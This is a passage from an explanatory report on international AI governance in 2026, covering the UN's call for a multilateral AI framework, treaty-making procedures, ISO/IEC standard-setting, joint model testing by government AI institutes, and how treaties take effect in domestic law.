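Guterres acted before the review. On 23 November 2026, the UN and Barbados held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. That September, 135 leaders had raised concerns about AI during the General Assembly's main week, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

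At the summit, Guterres asked member states to develop "within the next year" a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with independent and credible oversight. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists what he wanted it to include: agreed safety measures, testing methods, safeguards and standards; minimum rules on transparency; evaluation and oversight of the most advanced models by independent bodies; and help for every country in applying the framework. The list does not include incident reporting, but Guterres said at the same press conference that countries should be more open about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

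Guterres's "framework" could be a treaty, an Assembly resolution or a political declaration, since the word is not a legal category. His term "principles-based" suggests something fairly general. Some of the wording was also less definite than the headlines. The call he presented on the summit's behalf asked states to "begin discussions", which they could do without finishing anything in a year. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), an AFP report, called international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead.

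The summit's text, the Bridgetown Call to Action, is mainly about funding AI capacity in poorer countries. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI processors. The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a foreign model in an emergency, and said it had to be a condition of the sale. Macron reported by video that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris text, and he wanted companies to accept its principles in return for access to markets. Both ideas would need national or regional law. A UN framework might encourage governments to pass it, but Barbados could write the kill switch into its own legislation now. A large developer might stop selling there rather than accept the condition, so a small country has reason to want others to impose it too.

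On 24 November Guterres repeated his request to the Security Council for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He leaves office on 31 December, almost 11 months before the deadline he set, and the UN has not chosen his successor. The Assembly appoints the Secretary-General, but only on the Council's recommendation, so a candidate needs nine votes there and no veto.

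Ten informal Security Council polls had failed to produce a successor to Secretary-General António Guterres by the end of November. Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026) reports that Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica had 11 votes in favour and four against in the latest poll, with two permanent members opposing her. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates had eight in favour and five against, but only one permanent member opposed her. ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reports speculation among diplomats that a senior UN official might act as caretaker. The vacancy matters for AI because much of the UN's work on it has depended on Guterres. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists initiatives he announced in July that his successor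 will have to carry forward, including a fund and a capacity-building network. A caretaker could keep them running but would probably find it harder to push governments towards a framework.

### How a framework convention is made

If governments want more than principles, they could negotiate a framework convention, a treaty that sets out aims, general duties and permanent institutions and leaves the details to later treaties called protocols. The UN climate convention is an example.

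The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its first scientific assessment in 1990, before negotiations began. That December, the General Assembly created a committee, open to all members, to negotiate a climate convention. The committee had to finish by the Rio summit in June 1992, and it adopted a text that May. Adoption settled the wording but did not bind any state. More than 150 states signed the convention in Rio, but each still had to ratify it under its own procedures. It entered into force 90 days after the fiftieth ratification.

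The convention committed its parties to report their emissions and meet regularly. It did not impose firm limits on emissions, largely because the United States refused to accept them. Those limits came in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which states had to ratify separately. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it.

| Step | Climate convention | The same intervals, counted from December 2026 |
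|---|---|---|
| Assembly opens negotiations | December 1990 | December 2026 |
| Negotiators adopt the text | May 1992 | May 2028 |
| Convention enters into force | March 1994 | March 2030 |
| Parties adopt a protocol with binding limits | December 1997 | December 2033 |
| Protocol enters into force | February 2005 | February 2041 |

The right-hand column shows only one way AI negotiations could go. Negotiators could instead combine the general duties and the detailed rules in one treaty, or take far longer than the climate negotiators to agree on anything.

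### Applying the method to Singapore's proposal

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards" in his speech to the Assembly on 26 September 2026. Garekar reports that he offered it as one option to explore and said an international institution might also be needed to set common technical standards. He thought it was too late to ask for a halt in AI development. President Erdoğan of Türkiye also called for a common legal framework.

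Singapore would first need a General Assembly resolution to open negotiations. No country has a veto there, and the Assembly has started treaty talks over American opposition before. In December 2019 it voted 79 to 60 to begin work on a cybercrime convention, with the United States opposed, and it adopted the finished text five years later. A majority might also support an AI treaty, since 117 countries voted for the AI Panel's members, but governments can more easily vote for a group of scientists than for a treaty that would constrain their own companies.

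The negotiators could then use the convention itself to require each party to have a law on independent evaluation, share reports of serious incidents and attend a yearly conference. They could put the capability thresholds in paragraph (2) of the sample rule into a protocol, and the list of accepted test methods into a technical annex. Under the climate convention, a new technical annex takes effect after six months for every party that does not object, without another ratification. This procedure would suit AI, because evaluators would have to replace tests often, but it would also let officials change technical requirements with little attention from parliaments.

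The conditions for entry into force could determine whether the treaty ever takes effect. The Kyoto Protocol needed 55 ratifications, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States refused to ratify, the protocol could not take effect until Russia did. An AI treaty that applied the same percentage to computing power would give the United States a veto. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to estimates cited by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, so all other countries together could reach only about 25%. Requiring only a set number of ratifications would remove the veto, but the treaty might then take effect without the United States or China.

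### Legitimacy, speed and absent powers

Guterres told the Bridgetown summit that the UN has the legitimacy to lead on AI because it is the only body in which the whole world is represented. This argument has some merit. He said that 111 of the countries at the July Dialogue had never taken part in a discussion on AI before, whereas the Dutch list for the Paris Declaration names nine countries. People in the other countries will use frontier models and may suffer from their failures, so their governments have a fair claim to help write the rules. Wide participation also makes it harder to dismiss a standard as a way to protect American, Chinese or European companies.

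Taking part in UN talks does not give a country control over an AI developer. Nighat Dad, who has advised the UN on AI, told Stokel-Walker that the brakes are in the hands of a few companies and the governments that host them. The United States can reject a General Assembly resolution, decline to ratify a treaty or leave one it has joined. It withdrew from the Paris climate agreement twice, and in January 2026 President Trump ordered its withdrawal from the underlying UN climate convention. Negotiators often weaken a text to keep a great power's support, which they may lose anyway.

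Slow negotiation is at least as serious a problem. The Panel's July report cited a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, that length would grow more than fivefold in the 17 months that the climate negotiators needed for their text (2^(17/7) ≈ 5.4). A threshold that seemed sensible when talks began could therefore be useless by the time they ended. Annexes would reduce this problem but not remove it, because the parties would still have to agree on each change.

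If 60 countries ratified a treaty that required the sample rule, American developers would face the same basic requirement in those 60 markets, even if the United States refused to join. The US–China channel may do more to address the risks of training and internal testing than a convention that neither country joins.

Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told Stokel-Walker that governments should regulate at national or regional level wherever they can, while the UN should concentrate on problems that cross borders, such as detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them. This more modest division of work seems the best use of the UN's wide membership in the near term, because a warning system becomes more useful as more countries join.

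The UN could also publish a model law, similar to the baseline that Finlay and Bogantes Zamora want. The Assembly can recommend such a text by majority vote, even if the United States objects. A parliament with few AI specialists could then adopt it as written or with changes, without waiting for a treaty.

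## How technical standards for AI are written and tested

A model law would probably leave the details of a test, such as the hacking tasks and the score that counts as dangerous, to committees of technical experts. Most of their work on testing frontier models is still in draft.

### The bodies that write AI standards

The main international committee is SC 42, the AI subcommittee of JTC 1, which is the joint information technology committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its members are national standards bodies, such as BSI in Britain and ANSI in the United States, and each has one vote. Singapore hosted its plenary meeting in April 2026 and expected more than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts, according to EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). The expected experts included some from the United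 States and China, the two countries whose absence most weakened the Call for Control.

CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, and JTC 21 is their joint committee on AI. The European Commission can ask CEN and CENELEC to write "harmonised standards", which fill in the technical detail of EU product laws, as Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) explains. National bodies in Europe must adopt a finished European standard and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it, whereas ISO's members may ignore an ISO standard. JTC 21's work for the AI Act mainly concerns systems for high-risk uses such as recruitment, not frontier models.

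The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency whose full members are governments, also publishes AI standards. It can approve a routine technical text within weeks once the draft is ready, but texts with regulatory implications follow a slower procedure in which one government's opposition can block approval. A test that decides whether a company may release a model would very likely follow the slower procedure. The United States could therefore stop such a test more easily at the ITU than at ISO.

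National agencies can publish guidance without waiting for an international vote. NIST, the US standards agency, is the most influential of these on AI testing and houses CAISI, the federal AI testing centre. NIST also writes "zero drafts", early texts meant as a starting point for standards committees. It designed its zero draft on AI testing to fit with current and future ISO/IEC standards, and asked for comments on an outline by September 2025.

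### From proposal to published standard

Suppose a national body wants an international standard for testing whether AI agents can carry out cyberattacks. The table shows the steps its proposal would go through under the procedure that ISO/IEC (2024) set for JTC 1.

| Stage | What happens | What approval takes | Standard length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Members decide whether to start the project | Two-thirds of participating members that vote, and at least five that offer experts | 12 weeks |
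| Working draft | The experts write the text | Consensus in the working group | Not fixed |
| Committee draft | National bodies send comments | Consensus, as judged by the chair | 8 weeks, or up to 16 |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote on the draft | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | 8 weeks for translation, then 12 |
| Final approval | National bodies vote on the final text | The same majorities | 8 weeks |
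| Publication | Staff correct errors and publish | No vote | Up to 6 weeks |

Participating members are national bodies that have agreed to work on the committee's drafts and vote on them. Consensus means that no important group still opposes a substantial point, and it does not require unanimity. The chair must try to resolve any such opposition but can proceed if that fails.

At the later voting stages, nine negative votes out of 35 would defeat a draft. A negative vote counts only if the national body gives technical reasons, so a government that dislikes global rules on principle has to identify a technical fault in the test.

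The consultation, translation and votes alone take 48 weeks at their standard lengths, though committees can skip the final vote if the enquiry leads to no technical changes. JTC 1 gives each approved project 18, 24 or 36 months to reach publication and automatically cancels projects that miss their deadlines unless the committee acts. Published standards must be reviewed within five years, although members can start a revision earlier.

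AI developers move much faster than ISO. The slower of the rates that the UN's scientific panel cited has the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubling every seven months. If that continues, the length will grow about 35-fold over ISO's 36-month track (2^(36/7) ≈ 35). Hacking tasks that were hard when the project began could be too easy to distinguish between models by the time the standard is published. Definitions, statistical methods and report formats go out of date more slowly, so they suit ISO better than the tasks themselves.

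### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known AI standard, was published in December 2023. It sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to control its AI work. It prescribes no tests, so it avoids the problem of tests becoming outdated. The organisation must adopt an AI policy, assess risks, and consider how its systems could affect people and society. It must also compare its safeguards with a list of controls in an annex and justify leaving out any of those controls. The organisation then has to carry out internal audits and management reviews, and correct the failures they uncover. An outside certification body can check all this and issue a certificate.

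The standard sets no limit on a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could discover that its model helps non-experts make nerve gas, record the risk, have the responsible manager accept it, and still meet the standard if it followed its own process. A regulator could learn from the certificate that someone was responsible for the decision and kept records of it. Knowing this would help an evaluator exercise the right to records in paragraph (3) of the sample rule, but the certificate could not replace the evaluation.

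### Drafts for testing frontier models in 2026

SC 42's closest project to the sample rule is ISO/IEC 42119-8, which Singapore proposed and describes as the first international standard of its kind for testing generative AI. It covers red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, and ways to interpret and document results. In June 2026, ISO listed it as a newly registered project with a working group's draft. It will be a technical specification, which ISO can publish without the enquiry vote when a subject is not ready for a full standard. It applies to systems that take a written prompt and return text, which describes a chatbot better than an agent like the ones that broke into Hugging Face.

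Another proposal, ISO/IEC 26200, would leave out most frontier models. It was to be a framework for evaluating large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *ISO/IEC NP 26200* records that voting closed on 9 December 2025. The institute's *ISO/IEC PWI 26200* shows that by late January the proposal was back among the preliminary items, a category for subjects too immature to have target dates. It also shows that the proposal's scope excludes proprietary models, which include those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

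In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments until 31 March 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft voluntary guide to testing language models with fixed sets of questions and scoring the answers. The draft became the main basis for the first guidance from an international network of government testing bodies.

### The measurement network

Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they changed its mandate and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports. The network has no power to inspect developers and does not issue ISO standards, but its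 members can run joint tests and publish their findings within months. The US government still takes part, and NIST (2026) promised in February that CAISI would use the network's discussions to advocate for American interests and for rigorous measurement.

The network completed its first guidance in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) explains how to choose a test, obtain a model's best performance, record the settings and report uncertainty. It covers only automated evaluations, in which software grades the answers, and leaves the interpretation of results to other documents.

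Most of what the sample rule requires falls outside that scope. To find out whether a model helps a non-expert make a weapon, an evaluator would ideally compare people who have the model with people who have only an internet search. Testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack unaided requires testing it as an agent, and paragraph (3) calls for red teaming of the safeguards. The guidance excludes all three types of test, although it notes that many of its practices also apply to agents. The network plans to cover agents next, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a report from Britain's AI Security Institute.

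### Why three institutes scored one model differently

The network's first joint test shows how easily honest evaluators can disagree. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model with public weights. Their tests included GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions the text doesn't answer. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives the scores.

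| Institute | GSM8K, % correct | SQuAD2.0, score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (89.9 before debugging) | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

On the mathematics test, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore's first score was still 6.5 points below the American one. The institutes exchanged code and transcripts and traced the gap to how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and how much text the model could write. A correct solution can be marked wrong if the software extracts the wrong answer or the length limit cuts the solution off. After the institutes corrected the problem, Singapore's score rose to within 0.2 points of the American one.

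The gap on the reading test came from differences in method, not from a mistake. The American team asked the model to reason first, gave it detailed instructions and spent extra time improving them, while the other two teams used basic instructions. The American score was 9.4 points above the British one, far more than the margins of error allowed for, because they covered chance variation within each team's method but not the difference between methods. The British score was closer to what the model does with little help, and the American score was closer to what a determined user might get from it, so neither was the "true" score.

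Testing agents introduces more sources of disagreement. In July 2025 nine members, not including the United States, ran the network's third joint exercise. One part tested for fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, with about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 simulated tools. Two AI models graded the agents' conduct. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that human reviewers disagreed with one model in about 23% of cases and with the other in about 28%. The AI graders were more lenient than the human reviewers in most languages. Two countries that used different graders could therefore reach different verdicts on the same transcript.

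In the cybersecurity part of a joint exercise, British, Australian and EU testers gave two open-source models ten attempts at each task. One model became less accurate when testers increased the randomness of its output, while the other hardly changed. Doubling the limit on tokens, the word fragments that models process, from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no additional successes. But the models encountered faults in the test computers on 13–40% of the tasks they failed, so the scores may have understated their ability. The exercise was too small to rank the models, and its organisers meant it to improve methods. The full report, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), also treats the results as secondary.

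A country can take part without learning to run such a test alone. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the roles of all ten members in the three published exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya progressed from checking and labelling results to designing tasks, but the published records do not show it running a model. If Kenya adopted the sample rule now, it might have good questions for a fraud test but no secure way to run them on a frontier model.

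### What the sample rule would have to specify

For two countries to rely on each other's results, they would need a technical annex to the sample rule. One for cyberattacks might read as follows, with figures chosen only for illustration:

> The evaluator must test the version intended for release, with its safeguards switched off, on 400 tasks that the developer has not seen. The model must have a command line, the listed hacking tools and ten attempts at each task. Before the scored test, the evaluator must spend 200 hours using separate practice tasks to improve the model's instructions. A task counts as solved if the model succeeds in at least one attempt. The model crosses the threshold if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the share of tasks solved is above 20%.

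The 200 hours are for elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do. The annex sets the amount of work rather than the wording of prompts because a prompt that works with one model may fail with another. NAAIMES similarly says that evaluators should always score outputs in the same way, but that how far they standardise prompts depends on what they want to learn. It also advises them to keep practice tasks separate from scored ones, since they may otherwise tune their prompts to the test.

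Tools matter because a model with a command line can do things that a model limited to chat cannot. The evaluator would switch safeguards off for the annex's test because it measures capability, and would test the safeguards separately under paragraph (3). Both countries would also need to record which company's computers ran the model, because some providers compress models to save computing power, which can change their performance.

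The number of tasks in a test can decide whether a model crosses a legal threshold. Suppose a model solves 16% of the tasks, and a country compares the upper end of the confidence interval with a threshold of 20%. With 50 tasks, the interval runs from about 6% to 26%, so the model crosses the threshold. With 400 tasks, it runs from about 12.4% to 19.6%, so the model stays below. A country that looked only at the raw score would put the model below the threshold in both cases. Using the upper end gives developers a reason to pay for larger tests, because more tasks lower the upper end for the same score.

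Technical experts can estimate what a model at the 20% pass mark could do to a poorly defended hospital, but no experiment can establish that 20% is the right mark. A parliament or an accountable regulator should decide how much risk to accept in return for earlier access to the model, even if a committee writes the rest of the annex.

A detailed annex would still not catch every error. The three institutes found their scoring problem by comparing code and transcripts, so countries that recognise each other's tests should have a right to see those records. But transcripts of a successful cyberattack or weapons test are dangerous. According to UK AISI, Canada's institute recommends being open about aims and methods while withholding sensitive material such as cyber datasets. Governments would then have to share the full records through secure channels.

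### Who writes the rules that developers must meet

The legal scholar Ignacio Cofone argued in June 2026 that companies already make many of these choices by default. *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, published by Just Security, describes laws that require systems to be accurate or overseen by humans without specifying how accurate or what kind of oversight. The European bodies that were supposed to supply the detail missed an August 2025 deadline. Meanwhile, companies have to document their own interpretation of the law. If a system later harms someone, a court with no other benchmark may use the company's documents to decide what the law required.

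One of Cofone's examples is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm and wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud. A published limit on acceptable errors could have forced an earlier correction, but there was none. Cofone attributes the wider problem partly to a lack of people who understand both engineering and law, and partly to companies that benefit from loose wording and standards bodies that are underfunded. He wants engineers and lawyers to draft each provision together instead of reviewing each other's finished text.

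His cases concern high-risk uses of AI, but his argument applies at least as strongly to frontier models, which have even fewer finished standards. California's SB 53 leaves developers to write their own safety frameworks, and the sample rule leaves them to do much of the initial screening.

Completing the standards would not by itself remove companies' influence. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) found that 55% of the 143 JTC 21 members it identified represented companies or consultancies. The group campaigns against business lobbying, and its count does not measure who won particular arguments. The Ada Lovelace Institute reports that experts saw the time commitment, the opaque process and the dominance of industry voices as barriers to civil society groups. National bodies cast the formal votes, but people who can spend years on a draft have many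 chances to shape it before then.

Developers can reply that nobody else has the necessary expertise. They know how they trained a model and which methods bring out its abilities, and outsiders who write a test without that knowledge may measure the wrong thing. Cofone himself accepts that the company is closest to the system. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group, argues that outside assessment should complement internal safety work and that testing practice should advance alongside slower formal standards. *AI governance and standards* (2025), from the business group ICC, adds that the consensus process is meant to bring different interests together and find the best available technical solution.

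Developers' expertise is a good reason to have them help design tests, but a weak reason to let them choose the pass mark or judge their own results. The joint exercises show that public institutes can run demanding tests and find one another's errors, although those exercises used older models and focused on method. Cofone proposes checking whether a rule lets a regulator judge compliance "against something other than the provider's own choices". Paragraph (2) of the sample rule would fail that check. The national authority could fix this by publishing a minimum screening test, updating it whenever new models make it too easy, and requiring developers to report all results, including those below the threshold.

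## How a treaty becomes law inside a country

A parliament can make a minimum screening test binding by its own vote. If the government also commits to the test in a treaty, international law determines when that commitment binds the state, and the country's constitution determines whether a regulator or court can apply it to a company. A state may therefore be bound by treaty with fifty other governments to require the test, even though no developer within its borders has to comply with it.

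### From signature to entry into force

Once negotiators have settled a text, each government decides whether to sign. Signing alone seldom commits a state to the treaty's main duties, so a government that had signed an AI testing treaty could probably still permit untested releases while it decided whether to ratify. However, the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out most of the rules in this area, forbids a signatory from defeating the treaty's object and purpose unless it has made clear that it will not join.

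To ratify a treaty, a government obtains whatever approval its constitution requires and deposits a formal document with the treaty's custodian, often the UN or the organisation that hosted the talks. The treaty enters into force when enough states have done this to meet the conditions in its text. Until then, states that have ratified it do not have to carry out its duties. Afterwards, the Vienna Convention bars them from using their own law as an excuse for failing to do so. If a state's parliament refuses to pass a statute that the treaty requires, the state is in breach, even though parliament was free to refuse.

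### Monism and dualism

In a monist system, a treaty becomes part of national law once the state has ratified and published it, and a court can apply it without further legislation. In a dualist system, international and national law are separate, and a treaty does not change anyone's rights or duties within the country until the legislature enacts it.

Dualism protects parliament's power to make law. British ministers can ratify treaties, so if treaties took effect directly, ministers could make law without a vote in parliament. Monist constitutions usually address this risk by requiring parliament to approve important treaties before ratification. Under these constitutions, citizens can sometimes enforce a treaty against the state in an ordinary court.

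Countries mix the two models because each creates a problem for courts. Judges in a monist country cannot apply a clause that only requires governments to cooperate, so they have to decide which treaty provisions they can apply. Judges in dualist countries do not want to put the state in breach of a treaty by accident, so they interpret ambiguous statutes consistently with the country's treaties where they can.

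| Country | Approval before ratification | Effect at home | If a later statute conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | None needed, but the House of Commons can block | None until a statute enacts the treaty | The statute prevails |
| United States | Two-thirds of senators present | Federal law, if courts can apply it directly | The statute prevails |
| France | A statute, for most important treaties | Applies after publication, if precise enough | The treaty prevails |
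| Netherlands | Parliament, often by not objecting | Provisions that can bind everyone apply after publication | The treaty prevails |
| Germany | A federal statute, for most important treaties | Applies with the rank of a federal statute | The statute prevails |

The last column applies only to national courts. Even if a later statute overrides a treaty in those courts, the state is still responsible to the other parties for breaching the treaty.

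### The United Kingdom

The UK's Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires the government to lay most treaties before Parliament for 21 sitting days. If neither House votes against ratification in that time, ministers may ratify. If the Commons objects, a minister can start another 21-sitting-day period by explaining why the treaty should go ahead, but the Commons can object again each time. If only the Lords objects, the government can still ratify after giving its reasons. The Act does not guarantee a debate, and the government controls most of the Commons timetable, so the Commons' power to block a treaty is weaker in practice.

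Ratifying a treaty does not make it law in Britain. Britain ratified the European Convention on Human Rights in 1951, but people could not rely on its rights directly in British courts until the Human Rights Act took effect in 2000. For the sample rule, the government would normally ask Parliament to pass the statute before ratifying the treaty, so that it would not commit to other countries on a rule it could not enforce. No new statute is needed if existing British law already meets the treaty's requirements.

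### The United States

In American constitutional law, "treaty" has a narrower meaning than in international law. It covers only agreements that the President submits to the Senate, where two-thirds of the members present must consent. The President may then ratify the treaty but does not have to. The Constitution makes such treaties "the supreme Law of the Land", which resembles monism, but the Supreme Court has long held that judges can apply only some of them directly.

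The leading modern case is *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). Texas had sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, to death for murder. The police had not told him he could contact his consulate, though a treaty on consular relations required them to. In 2004 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, ruled that the United States had violated the rights of 51 Mexicans, including Medellín, and must reconsider their cases. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply.

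The Supreme Court accepted that the ruling bound the United States under international law, but held by six votes to three that the Texas courts did not have to obey it. Under the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions. The majority read those words as a promise of future action by Congress and the President, not as an instruction to judges. It also held that Bush could not turn the promise into domestic law on his own, and Texas executed Medellín that August.

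The wording of an AI treaty would therefore matter a great deal in an American court. A clause such as "Each Party shall adopt measures on testing" would almost certainly need a statute before courts could enforce it. "No developer may release a model before an independent evaluator has tested it" would have a better chance of being enforced without one, although the Senate often attaches a declaration that courts may not apply a treaty directly. Some people want an international institution to decide when a model has crossed a danger threshold. Under *Medellín*, American courts would probably not enforce its decisions unless Congress gave them legal force, just as they did not enforce the ruling on the 51 Mexicans.

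Even a precise treaty can leave a government without the powers it needs to carry it out. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing statute until October 1998. In between, the country had to give other states declarations about its chemical industry but lacked adequate means to make companies supply the information.

US presidents conclude most of the country's binding international agreements without a two-thirds Senate vote. Congress can approve an agreement by passing an ordinary bill in both houses, as it did with the North American Free Trade Agreement in 1993. The Senate passed that bill by 61 votes to 38, too few for a treaty. This route would suit the sample rule, because Congress could approve the international promise and create the regulator and fines in one act. But senators can delay most bills unless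 60 of them vote to end debate, so this route may be only slightly easier than getting the 67 votes a treaty needs when all 100 senators vote.

The President can also make an executive agreement alone if it stays within the powers that the Constitution or existing statutes already grant. The Obama administration joined the Minamata Convention on mercury pollution this way in 2013 because existing law already let it carry out the treaty's duties. A President might be able to adopt part of the sample rule the same way. President Biden used a 1950 statute, the Defense Production Act, to order developers of the largest models to report safety test results, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A later President could revive such reporting and promise it to other countries, but a successor could cancel both the reporting and the promise, and a court might find that the statute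 does not authorize the requirement.

### France, the Netherlands and Germany

Article 55 of the French constitution gives a ratified and published treaty higher authority than a statute, provided that the other party also applies it. A French court will set aside a conflicting statute, even a newer one, if the treaty provision has direct effect. In 2012 the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, held that a provision has direct effect if it does more than regulate relations between states and needs no further measure to affect individuals. The court added that a provision may qualify even if its wording addresses only states. This test is less strict than the one in *Medellín*, but a rule about testing would still have difficulty meeting the condition that no further measure is needed.

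The Dutch constitution is among the most open to international law. Under Article 93, treaty provisions and decisions of international institutions become binding on everyone once published, if their content is capable of binding everyone. Under Article 94, courts must not apply Dutch legislation that conflicts with these provisions or decisions. A future AI institution's decision about a particular model could therefore have direct force in the Netherlands, while the same decision would need a statute in the United States.

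A Dutch smoking case shows that a court can use a treaty to override part of a national law. The World Health Organization's tobacco convention requires each party to adopt effective measures against smoke in indoor public places. Dutch law banned smoking in cafés but exempted small ones run by their owners without staff. In 2014 the Supreme Court found the treaty provision clear enough to apply and set the exemption aside. If the Netherlands enacted the sample rule with an exemption for models with public weights, and a treaty required testing for all frontier models, a court could remove that exemption in the same way. But in the smoking case, a general ban already existed and covered the small cafés once the exemption was gone. If Dutch law had no testing rule at all, a judge could declare the state at fault but could hardly set up an agency to carry out inspections.

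Germany is harder to classify. Article 59(2) of its Basic Law requires a federal statute before ratification of treaties that concern political relations or matters of federal legislation. The statute authorises ratification and brings the treaty's text into German law, so courts apply the treaty itself where it is precise enough. Because the text has only the rank of a federal statute, parliament can override it with a later statute. The Federal Constitutional Court confirmed this in 2015, in a case about a tax treaty with Turkey. A treaty would therefore protect the sample rule from a change of government less in Germany than in France or the Netherlands.

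### What even a monist country would have to add

Suppose a treaty contained all four paragraphs of the sample rule, word for word, and the Netherlands ratified it. The text refers to "the national authority" without naming one. It requires evaluators to be "qualified" without saying who decides, and sets no penalty for releasing an untested model. No court can impose a fine that the law does not provide. The Dutch parliament would still need to pass something like this, with figures chosen for illustration:

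> (5) The AI Safety Inspectorate is the national authority. It approves evaluators for three years and may withdraw approval.
>
> (6) The Inspectorate may order a developer to produce records, and to suspend a release that breaches paragraph (1).
>
> (7) The Inspectorate may fine a developer that breaches paragraph (1) or (4) up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover.
>
> (8) A developer may appeal to the administrative court within six weeks. The order stays in force during the appeal unless the court suspends it.

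Treaties seldom contain such clauses because governments have different courts, agencies and traditions of punishment, and would take years to agree on a single set. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals made since 2023, recommends a more ambitious treaty, with a computing threshold above which development needs rigorous oversight, including mandatory audits of models, information security and governance. Auditors under such a treaty would need a legal right to enter a company's data centre, and somebody would need the power to penalise a company that refused them entry. In almost every country, national legislation would have to provide both.

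Direct effect would let courts remove exemptions from the sample rule and prevent a later parliament from quietly weakening the law in countries where treaties outrank statutes. However, it cannot set up the system the rule needs.

### What the Council of Europe convention requires

The Council of Europe's AI convention (Council of Europe, 2024), which opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024, is a binding treaty that leaves much to its parties. It aims to keep activities throughout the life of an AI system consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Nearly every duty begins with "Each Party shall adopt or maintain measures" or similar words. Parties must protect privacy, equality and democratic processes, give people harmed by AI a way to complain, and set up a system for managing risks. They must also consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or ban.

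| Sample rule | Closest duty in the convention | What parliament would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation before release | Require testing before first use "where appropriate" (Article 16) | An outside evaluator, and a ban on release without one |
| Capability threshold | Match measures to the severity and probability of harm (Articles 1 and 16) | The threshold |
| Evaluator's access to records | Documentation for bodies authorised to see it (Article 14) | The evaluator's right to see it |
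| Incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours | Monitor for risks and adverse impacts (Article 16) | The duty to report, and the deadlines |

Parties can take "measures" under the treaty without passing legislation. In its explanatory report, which is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, the Council of Europe (2024) says that keeping an existing law may be as good as passing a new one. Parties may also use guidance, court decisions, agreements with industry and other non-binding measures. This flexibility made the treaty acceptable to states with very different legal systems, and eleven non-European states, including the United States and Japan, took part in the negotiations. Two parties could therefore both comply fully even if one fined developers for skipping tests and the other published advice.

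Under Article 3, the convention's duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other private companies, each party must declare whether it will apply the same principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* links this treatment of public and private actors to the treaty's origin in the Council of Europe. The choice is central for frontier models because private companies build nearly all of them. Norway declared that it would apply the obligations to companies, while Ukraine chose other measures, according to the Dutch treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). Ukraine's measures must still fit the treaty's object and purpose, so it cannot do nothing. But a party may amend its declaration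 at any time, so Norway could switch to the looser option without anyone's approval.

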